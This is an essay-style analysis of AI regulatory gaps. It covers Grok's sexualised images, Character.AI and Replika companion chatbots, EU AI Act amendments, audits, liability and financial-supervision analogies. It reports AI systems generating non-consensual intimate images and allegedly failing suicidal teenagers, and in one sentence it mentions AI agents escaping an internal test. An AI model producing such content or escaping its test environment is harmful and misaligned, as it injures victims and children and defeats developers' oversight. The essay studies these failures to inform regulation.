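Even where Ofcom plainly had power, it was slow. It is making no findings for now on X's duties towards children, and is still gathering evidence on the rest (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*). Part of the difficulty is that Ofcom needs about as much evidence to get a court to disrupt a service during an investigation as it would for a final order, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Griffiths suggested a lower threshold and a new power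 for Ofcom to order urgent steps itself, because court proceedings are unlikely to be quick. Speed matters because, at the estimated peak, Grok was producing roughly a quarter of a million sexualised images a day.

### The prohibition that began on 2 December

The EU responded by adding a new ban to the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal to amend the Act, from November 2025, contained nothing on such images. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces the ban to March 2026, when the Council and the European Parliament each included a version in their negotiating positions. The final text was adopted in July and published while the Commission was still investigating a breach of an existing law.

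The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. It applies whatever the system's risk class. The provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make such material. This catches the "nudifier" apps that advertise what they do.
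- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

The second test is the relevant one for Grok. A provider can't avoid it by describing its product as a general image editor, so it is much stricter than the intended-purpose test that decides most classification under the Act. In January 2026 anyone could get the result with a one-sentence prompt, so Grok would very probably have failed the test.

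A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency would not break it by using a badly protected image editor for a shoe campaign, or if its software produced a nude by accident. The definition of deployer leaves out people who use AI privately, so the ban does not cover a teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image of a classmate. That conduct is left to national criminal law, which EU states have until June 2027 to bring into line with a 2024 directive on violence against women.

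It is unclear how good the safeguards have to be. Suppose an image editor gets 10,000 requests a day for nude images of real people, and its filters stop 99.5% of them. It would still make 50 such images a day, or about 18,000 a year. The preamble to the European Union's amendment treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until they are final, a provider with a 99.5% filter has to guess whether it complies. If it guesses wrong, the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

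The ban also excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or explicit activity. Legislators excluded these because clothing shops offer virtual try-on tools. But a large share of the Grok images that prompted the ban showed women in bikinis or underwear, and an app that produced only such images could still be lawful under the new rule. The GDPR has no such exclusion, because it requires a legal basis for using the woman's photograph at all.

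The Commission now has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act against AI systems built into very large platforms, so one institution will handle both the AI Act and the DSA for Grok on X. However, the preamble makes the platform's DSA risk assessment the first point of entry for supervising such systems, and X left Grok out of that assessment. The preamble also allows officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, a limit that legislators set to protect the company's rights.

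### Deepfakes of politicians on small websites

Most nudifier apps are not attached to a famous platform. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It linked 50 members to such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online at the time. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier. The other categories were weaker evidence, such as search results for pages that no longer existed. The total of 50 therefore measures exposure to this trade more than it counts victims of finished images.

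Shultz and colleagues consider the GDPR "very clear" that such images are unlawful, and blame enforcement. Victims have to find the images and complain, and the operators are often anonymous or outside Europe. The DSA's strongest duties do not apply to the small sites, which is a threshold gap. Those duties do apply to Google, but the search found that its results still listed pages from the deepfake site CFAKE for ten members nearly four months after the authorities had seized it.

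The Italian data protection authority had already used the GDPR against a nudifier in October 2025, when it ordered the operator of Clothoff to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The new ban defines the offence more clearly and allows bigger fines, but an operator based offshore, for example in the Caribbean, can ignore either law.

The Grok images are best explained as an enforcement failure. The DSA and the GDPR both applied, and the company had European offices and money to lose. The scope gap over the stand-alone app and the delay to the British offence made matters somewhat worse. The division between regulators is harder to blame. The worst of the harm lasted about two weeks, and X had imposed both restrictions before the Commission or the ICO opened an investigation. A single authority that opened every case on 12 January would have been just as late. The risk assessment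 that the DSA required before launch could have helped, and it needed no coordination between regulators.

### Two deaths and Character.AI

Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends, partners or fictional characters, fit this explanation much less well. Character.AI let users as young as 13 in the United States hold long conversations with characters that other users had designed. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, had both talked to the company's characters at length. Peralta died by suicide in November 2023, and Setzer died by suicide three months later.

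Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the app had drawn her son into an emotional and sexualised relationship and had failed to respond properly when he talked about killing himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the design claims and declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech. Other families also sued, including Juliana's. Suicide rarely has one cause, and no court has decided whether the chatbot caused a death, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026.

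At the time of the deaths, each body of law that might have applied stopped short:

- **Device rules.** Character.AI sold entertainment and claimed no medical purpose, so the FDA had nothing to review, even though users told the characters things they might otherwise have told a therapist.
- **Data rules.** The United States has no general privacy law at federal level. The federal law on children's data protects those under 13, so it missed both teenagers by a year or two.
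- **AI rules.** No American statute addressed how a companion chatbot should behave.
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission could have treated the design as an unfair practice. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protected children in September 2025, nineteen months after Sewell's death.

More rules would have applied to the same product in the EU, though most took effect later. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator might well apply this ban to a companion that encouraged a child's despair, but it would have to show that the system materially distorted the child's behaviour, which means reconstructing months of private conversation. Companions are not on the Act's high-risk list, so their makers do not have to test for such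 dangers beforehand.

In Britain, a companion chatbot's private conversations mostly fall into the gap that Ofcom found with Grok. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* describes an investigation of Novi, a companion chatbot company, that Ofcom opened in the same month as its investigation of X. The Novi investigation concerns the age checks that the Online Safety Act requires for pornography. A British companion site can therefore face action under the Act for showing a 14-year-old a sexual picture, while the Act's main duties don't cover what it writes to the same child about suicide in a private chat.

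### Italy's order against Replika

Italy's data protection authority had already acted against a companion chatbot, Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka. Replika offers a single companion that remembers its user and can act as a friend or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023 the authority ordered Luka to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. It was worried about children and emotionally fragile people. Replika asked for little more than a name, an email address and a gender, and gave replies that were unsuitable for minors.

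The order came a year before Sewell Setzer died. Under the GDPR the authority could impose it immediately and investigate afterwards, which is close to the power that Griffiths wants for Ofcom. The final decision did not come until April 2025, when the authority fined Luka €5 million for identifying no proper legal basis for the processing, giving users an inadequate privacy notice, and having no effective way to check ages. It also began a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

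None of these grounds concerns how a companion chatbot should respond when a user says life isn't worth living. Luka could have satisfied the authority with a legal basis, a better notice and a working age check, and still run a chatbot that responded badly to a suicidal adult. But the age check alone would have mattered a great deal for a 14-year-old, so a data rule that covers only part of the problem can still prevent its worst harms.

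### State laws that followed the lawsuits

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's (Senate Bill 243) in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. They differ in other ways:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that it is not human | At the start, then every three hours of continuing use | If a reasonable person might be misled |
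| Minors | No separate duties | If the operator knows the user is a minor: a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content |
| Who can enforce it | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue, for at least $1,000 a violation |

Unlike any general privacy or device law, these laws regulate the conversation, but they have gaps. California's protections for minors depend on what the operator knows, so an operator that never asks for proof of age owes them to fewer children. The three-hour reminder is based on continuing use, so a teenager who talks to a companion for more than three hours a day, in ten sessions of twenty minutes, might never see it, depending on how the operator counts.

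Under pressure from lawsuits and the press, Character.AI closed open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, before the California law took effect. Litigation changed the product's design before any regulator did.

### The chats in the bankruptcy

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its assets included years of intimate conversations with users, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of these chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

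Under American bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company can sell personal data if the sale is consistent with its privacy policy. Otherwise, a judge has to approve the sale after an independent ombudsman has looked at the effect on customers. This rule protects little beyond what the company promised. Federal health privacy law would still protect a therapist's notes in a bankruptcy, but not the same confession typed to a chatbot character, because a chatbot company is not a health provider.

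In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but the court still has to approve the sale. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. This exception can protect children only where the company knows their age, so the conversations of a 15-year-old who signed up as a 25-year-old may still go to the buyer.

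### One regulator in February 2024

If the United States had merged its agencies into a single AI regulator by the time Sewell Setzer was using the app, that regulator would have had the FDA's power over devices, the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices and the federal protection for children's data. It would still have had no rule on how a companion chatbot should talk to a 14-year-old, because neither Congress nor the states had written one. Its best tool would have been the ban on unfair practices, which the Federal Trade Commission already had and did not use in time. The companion case is therefore mainly a scope gap, meaning that no legislature had dealt with the conduct. It also involved a threshold gap at the age of 13 and some slow enforcement of general law.

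There is a better argument that divided knowledge contributed. The company had the conversations, the parents saw their child withdrawing, and neither had the other's information. Juliana Peralta died three months before Sewell, and nobody had a duty to tell the company, a regulator or other parents that a chatbot might have been involved. An incident-reporting rule for companion chatbots might have produced a warning in those three months, but only if somebody had connected her death with the app that quickly. Her family did not sue until September 2025.

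Italy's order against Replika weakens the argument further. It named children as the main concern a year before Sewell's death. It was also public and widely reported, so American officials who wanted to act on companion chatbots could have known about it.

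## Integrated alternatives

EU legislators have tried to join up some of the rules on AI. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Parliament passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Besides postponing deadlines, the amendment changed which law applies to some AI systems and which authority supervises them.

### Moving machinery into its own law

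Suppose a manufacturer sells a forklift with an AI system that detects people and brakes before a collision. Before the amendment, the braking system would have had to comply with the AI Act as a safety component, and the whole forklift with machinery law. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, says the manufacturer in principle no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act.

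Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by *delegated act*, a rule that the Commission writes and that the Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026). Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's.

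The requirements have to apply by 2 August 2028, the same day the AI Act's duties for other products begin. If the Commission is late, workers will wait longer than they would have under the AI Act, because its duties would have started automatically and the new ones need a finished delegated act. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can add two more. To allow for all four months, the Commission would have to finish by about the start of April 2028, and forklift designers would want to see the text long before that.

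Trade unions oppose the move for this reason. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a warehouse worker and leaves no record of why. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace one that is missing. In an earlier statement, reprinted in EAKL's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), the confederation called the move unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. It has a point, since the Act already let manufacturers deal with AI risks inside their existing risk and quality systems.

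But machinery will still be regulated before 2028. From January 2027, the new Machinery Regulation will require an outside assessor to check safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, although it is unclear whether this covers a model that stops learning before sale. It also requires software-based safety systems to record data about their decisions. Manufacturers keep those records for the authorities, so the driver and the safety representative might never see them.

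Ståhl and Romani also worry that lawmakers could narrow the definition of "safety component" enough to exclude AI braking. The amendment excludes AI that serves only convenience or performance, but a system whose failure would endanger people still counts, so the definition clearly covers the forklift's brake.

Under the AI Act, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This notice would not be guaranteed even if the Commission met every deadline, because the Commission does not have to carry the duty into machinery law. The warehouse would then have to give notice only if national workplace law contained a similar duty.

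### Switching off duplicate duties

Toys, lifts and medical devices stay under both the AI Act and their own product laws. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties their makers may drop because the product law gives equivalent protection.

A lift might use an AI system to detect passengers caught in its doors. If lift law requires a risk assessment as good as the AI Act's, the manufacturer could do one instead of two. If lift law has no rules on training data, the AI Act's data rules would still apply. This requirement-by-requirement approach is more precise than moving a whole industry to different rules, as legislators did with machinery.

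Equivalence is hard to judge because two laws can both require "risk management" while only one makes the manufacturer check whether the detector works worse for small children. The judgement can also go out of date. If lawmakers later relax lift law, the AI Act duty will still not apply until the Commission changes its delegated act. Medical devices could soon raise the same problem, since the Parliament and the Council are already considering a revision of the device regulations.

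The list of duties that the European Commission may limit includes Article 25, which requires a model company to agree in writing what information it will give to the maker of a high-risk product. Product laws seldom have a comparable duty, so a comparison with them should not lead the Commission to limit Article 25. Dropping it would save very little paperwork and would reopen a gap in the information passed from model companies to product makers. The list does not include the duties of hospitals and other deployers.

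### One supervisor for a company's model and its products

The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models. It is now also the only AI Act supervisor of systems that run on such a model when the same corporate group makes both. The exceptions are products covered by product law, critical infrastructure, the courts, and some systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

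Suppose a model company sells its own tool for screening job applicants, and a start-up sells a rival tool that runs on the same model. The AI Office supervises the model and the company's own tool, but a national authority supervises the start-up's tool. The national authority also supervises any employer that buys either tool. The amendment thus unites supervision where one corporate group already has all the information, but leaves it divided where information has to pass between companies.

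A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office oversees can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months and give its reasons if it declines. This duty to reply partly answers Buzbee's worry that regulators leave shared problems to each other. But four months is a long time for a fast-moving harm such as the Grok episode, the worst of which lasted about two weeks.

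For AI built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act (DSA) comes first. Graux and colleagues point to a presumption in the AI Act's preamble that a platform that manages its risks properly under the DSA has normally also met the AI Act's risk duties for its models, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This saves the platform from writing two assessments, but a risk it leaves out may go unassessed under both laws. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

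Some friction between the DSA and the AI Act will remain. According to MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem*, their risk assessments follow different methods, and a November 2025 Commission report comparing the DSA with more than fifty other laws found the AI Act among those most often linked to overlaps or ambiguities.

Information collected under one law may be used under the other only if the company agrees, which also creates a hand-over gap inside a single authority. Suppose the AI Office demands an image generator's test results and learns that its filter fails once in every 50 attempts. The DSA team in the same institution cannot use those results without the company's consent. It can demand them from the company separately, but only if it knows to ask.

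Legislators gave more access to bodies that protect fundamental rights. A national equality body can get AI Act documentation from the national AI authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. In the hiring example with two separately fair tools, the equality body could collect both vendors' documentation, but it would still have to ask the employer how many people from each group passed both tools.

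### Too much simplification or too little

*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that industry found the EU's deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo called the changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real" because legislators mostly moved the dates and left the difficulties in place. She praised the ban on non-consensual intimate images as an example of finding a specific problem and fixing it.

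The technical standards are meant to work for health care, policing and education alike, but Raposo thinks a standard that suits one may be close to meaningless for another. She also notes that few organisations can check a product under several laws at once. The amendment lets existing product assessors check AI requirements too, but they have to apply for a separate AI designation by late January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin. If few apply, that would support her concern about the shortage of assessors.

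She also argued that uncertainty favours companies with the lawyers, money and time to deal with it. The unions would disagree with her about how much regulation high-risk AI needs, but both objections arise because a duty without a workable standard, or a deadline without a finished rule, leaves manufacturers unsure how to comply and protects nobody in the meantime.

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the machinery move but thought that legislators had failed medical device makers, who remain under two laws. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer at up to €600,000 in the first year. This is an industry estimate, based on a report from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm. AI requirements for machinery have to return by August 2028, so the lasting saving is from avoiding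 a second assessment and its paperwork, which DIGITALEUROPE did not estimate separately.

### Other designs and the failures they would fix

The amendment rearranges the existing laws. Other proposals would change more, and they differ a good deal in which of the six kinds of failure they could prevent:

| Design | Scope gap | Threshold gap | Timing gap | Hand-over gap | Combination failure | Enforcement failure |
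|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI statute with a lead agency | Partly | Moves the line | No | Partly | Only with a duty to test the whole | No |
| Cooperation between existing regulators | No | No | No | Partly | Rarely | Partly |
| Consolidated digital law and national regulators | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | Only if one chamber has the task | Partly |
| Regulation of the developing company | Partly | Moves the line | No | Within one company | No | Partly |
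| Audits of company, model and application | No | No | No | Yes, if results must travel | Yes, if auditors test the whole in use | No |
| Liability for harm | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly, after the harm | Partly | Partly |

No design fixes timing gaps, because every new rule needs a starting date. The larger the reform, the longer the wait tends to be.

### South Korea's single statute

South Korea's Framework Act on AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is a single law that both promotes and regulates AI under the Ministry of Science and ICT. Businesses must tell people when they use generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for health care, hiring and loans. Makers of high-impact systems must manage risks and provide for human oversight, and developers of the largest models have extra safety duties.

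Even this law left personal data with the privacy regulator and medical devices with the food and drug ministry. A company that has taken equivalent steps under certain other laws counts as having met its high-impact duties. The EU plans a similar rule for lifts and toys. Someone therefore still has to decide where AI law ends and data law or product law begins.

The Act also has a scope gap. Under the ministry's guidance, a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool is generally a "user" and does not have the duties of a business that supplies AI. Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, objected that the Act protects users such as hospitals and banks more than the patients and borrowers whom the systems affect. In the earlier sepsis alarm example, the maker would have duties under the Act, but a hospital that raised the alarm threshold would not.

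There is little evidence on enforcement. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Companies first decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact, though they can ask the ministry to confirm it. South Korea's first year shows that a country can pass and launch a single statute, but there is not yet evidence that the statute prevents harm.

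### Britain's cooperating regulators and the Parliament study's model

Britain has no general AI statute. Its competition, privacy, communications and financial conduct regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which began in 2020. From April 2024 the forum ran a one-year pilot in which a company with a question for more than one of the four regulators could get a single informal answer. That is useful to a bank whose chatbot raises both privacy and consumer questions. The medicines and devices regulator is not a member, so the company behind the triage assistant would have had to ask about device law separately.

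The forum cannot give any regulator new powers or order one to act. Cooperation may have helped the Information Commissioner's Office to open its Grok investigation on the day that Ofcom, another member, explained the limits of its powers. But the privacy regulator could act only because data protection law already covered the company behind the chatbot, so the overlap in the laws mattered more than the cooperation.

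Graux and colleagues treat the British forum and a similar Dutch platform as a first step towards something much bigger. Their ideal has three parts:

- a statement of common principles for all EU digital law
- broad laws on subjects such as fundamental rights, competition and product compliance, with no separate AI Act or Data Act
- preferably one digital regulator in each country, divided into chambers with different expertise

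National regulators would refer important questions to the EU level, and the EU's answer would override conflicting national opinions. Companies could get an EU certificate that gave them limited protection against claims of non-compliance. Graux and colleagues themselves call the model naïve in the short or even medium term, and offer it as a standard for judging smaller reforms.

This regulatory model would close many gaps in scope, because broad laws don't need a new definition for every technology. But its chambers would recreate the old boundaries, just as agencies kept quarrelling after they were merged into the Department of Homeland Security. A company could also use its certificate to deflect blame when its product fails in a setting nobody tested.

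One of the smaller but more interesting suggestions is a *macro-prudential* function. The term comes from bank supervision and means watching the whole system as well as each firm. The function would look for companies that many others depend on, regardless of the size of their models. That could catch the shared error in the earlier example of five banks using the same vendor's model.

Another proposal would exempt deployers from some duties if they use a standard system in a standard way with set precautions. Graux and colleagues find it wasteful for each deployer to do its own assessment when many use the same system for the same purpose. They are surely right about a spelling tool, but the exemption would be dangerous for a sepsis alarm, because hospitals needed very different thresholds for the same product.

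### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that lawmakers regulate the largest AI developers as companies, identified by a measure such as their spending on AI research. The same model size can indicate different capabilities as methods improve, and some dangers arise from what a company does with a model before it sells anything. When OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test in July 2026, the AI Act largely did not apply because it excludes research, but a rule about how the company runs its tests would have.

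California has a partial version. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The harms to the misranked patient and the refused borrower are far below that threshold. Character.AI was also far from meeting the Act's thresholds, in revenue and in the kind of harm involved.

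In 2017 the FDA began a pilot to test regulating companies for smaller products. It worked with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, to see whether it could approve a software maker's methods and then review each product more lightly. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers. Good methods also do not guarantee that a product will work well in a particular place. Epic could have had an excellent development process and still sold hospitals the sepsis alarm that performed badly in Michigan.

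Company rules are best at making one firm combine what its own departments know, but they cannot make a vendor, a hospital and a model company combine what each of them knows. A regulator of the triage start-up's model supplier would learn a lot about the supplier's safety team but nothing about the emergency department.

### Audits at three levels

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three kinds of audit, with each auditor passing its findings to the others. A *governance audit* examines the company that makes the model, a *model audit* tests the model before release, and an *application audit* examines a product that uses it. In the triage example, the model auditor would find the weakness with the regional dialect, and the application auditor would then know to test the assistant on patients who speak it.

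This approach comes closest to fixing the hand-over gap, provided the law obliges auditors to share results. Whether it catches combination failures depends on what counts as the application. If auditors test the CV screener and the interview scorer as separate applications, both pass. If they treat the employer's whole hiring process as the application, they would compare the final pass rates and find the bias.

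A regulator can't audit every hospital and employer, but it could sample them. If 10,000 hospitals use a tool and it fails badly in 5% of them, an auditor who visits 200 at random would expect to find ten failures and would almost certainly find at least one. If it fails in only one hospital in 1,000, the same auditor has about an 82% chance of finding none. Sampling therefore works well for common problems but often misses rare ones, so regulators would still need incident reports to find those.

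Experience with compulsory audits is discouraging. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias each year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found published results for only 18 of 391 employers. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its tool does not influence decisions enough to be covered. But the city relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17 possible problems.

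### Liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, except free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. An injured person will have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

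Three features matter for divided regulation:

- **Components.** If a defective model makes a triage assistant defective, the patient can claim against the start-up, the model company or both. The patient need not work out which of them caused the fault.
- **Evidence.** A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
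- **Complexity.** If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The directive has no list of high-risk uses, so a maker gains much less from describing a triage assistant as a queue-ordering tool. It also applies to the finished product, which is useful when each part has passed its own test.

It covers only some harms: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and the loss of certain property or private data. A wrongly refused loan or an unfair rejection by two hiring tools does not count by itself. The Commission had proposed a companion directive to help people who sue over other harms from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims under it are made against makers, so a hospital that chose a bad alarm threshold would face ordinary negligence law instead.

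Liability also depends on other regulation. Courts must presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. For many AI systems, those requirements will be the AI Act's high-risk duties, which do not apply yet. A patient harmed next month by a new queue-ordering assistant could use the new directive but would have few AI safety rules to cite. If the hospital installed the assistant in November, the old directive of 1985 would apply, and lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product under it.

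A company also pays only for the harm that people can trace to it. Suppose a fault injures 20 people a year at an average cost of €100,000, or €2 million in total. If one in ten victims discovers the cause and wins compensation, the company pays €200,000. It would then have no financial reason to spend €500,000 a year on a repair that would save its victims €2 million. Hospitals seldom tell patients that software ranked them, so the real share may be lower than one in ten.

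### AIG and the supervisor that covered the whole group

Financial regulators have tried both divided and integrated supervision for much longer than AI regulators have. AIG, a huge American insurance group, is often used as an example of the effects of divided supervision. State regulators supervised its American insurance companies, while its unit AIG Financial Products sold *credit default swaps*, contracts that required AIG to pay if other companies' investments failed. Many of those investments were tied to risky mortgages. Congress had excluded most swaps from federal market regulation in 2000. When mortgage investments lost value and AIG's credit rating fell in September 2008, its customers demanded cash that it did not have. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and total government support later reached about $182 billion.

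But AIG did have a federal supervisor for the whole group. Because AIG owned a small savings bank, the Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the parent company and could examine Financial Products. The agency specialised in savings banks and underestimated the risk of the swaps. Its acting head told Congress in 2009 that it should have taken a different approach to them. The swaps law left a gap in scope, but the group supervisor's failure was one of enforcement.

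State regulators also missed the risks at AIG's insurance companies, which lost about $20 billion on investments bought with cash from lending out their securities. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2011 and divided its work among three other agencies.

A general AI supervisor could easily end up in the same position. It would have authority over a hospital's triage assistant, a bank's credit model and a forklift's brake, but it might have nobody on staff who understood sepsis. Its broad authority would be of little use without the expertise to know where to look for problems.

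### Britain's single financial regulator

Britain went further than the United States. The banks BCCI and Barings collapsed in the 1990s while the Bank of England supervised them. In response to such failures under divided supervision, the government merged banking, insurance and investment regulation into the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA took over bank supervision in 1998 and had its full powers from December 2001.

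In September 2007 customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, to withdraw their savings. The bank had relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets, which stopped lending to it. The FSA supervised the bank without competition or obstruction from other agencies. Its internal audit in 2008 found that supervisors had scheduled a full review only every three years and had given the bank no programme for reducing its risks.

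The FSA oversaw both the safety of banks and how firms treated customers. Adair Turner, its chairman from 2008, accepted that it had focused too much on individual firms and too little on the system as a whole. The Bank of England was responsible for financial stability but no longer supervised banks. So even after most of the regulators had merged, no one was clearly responsible for the danger of many banks doing the same thing at once.

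In April 2013 the government split the FSA into the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees their treatment of customers and the conduct of markets. The reform also gave a Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England the job of watching for risks across the whole financial system and the power to direct the two regulators on certain matters.

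The American and British cases cannot prove that one structure is better. Banks failed under many regulators in the United States and under one in Britain, while Canada, which also divides financial regulation among several bodies, came through the crisis without a major bank failure. But Britain's reform is informative because when the government divided its single regulator, it also created the Financial Policy Committee, which has a duty to look for risks across firms. As part of that duty, the committee examined in April 2025 what could happen if many financial firms relied on the same AI models and made the same mistakes together.
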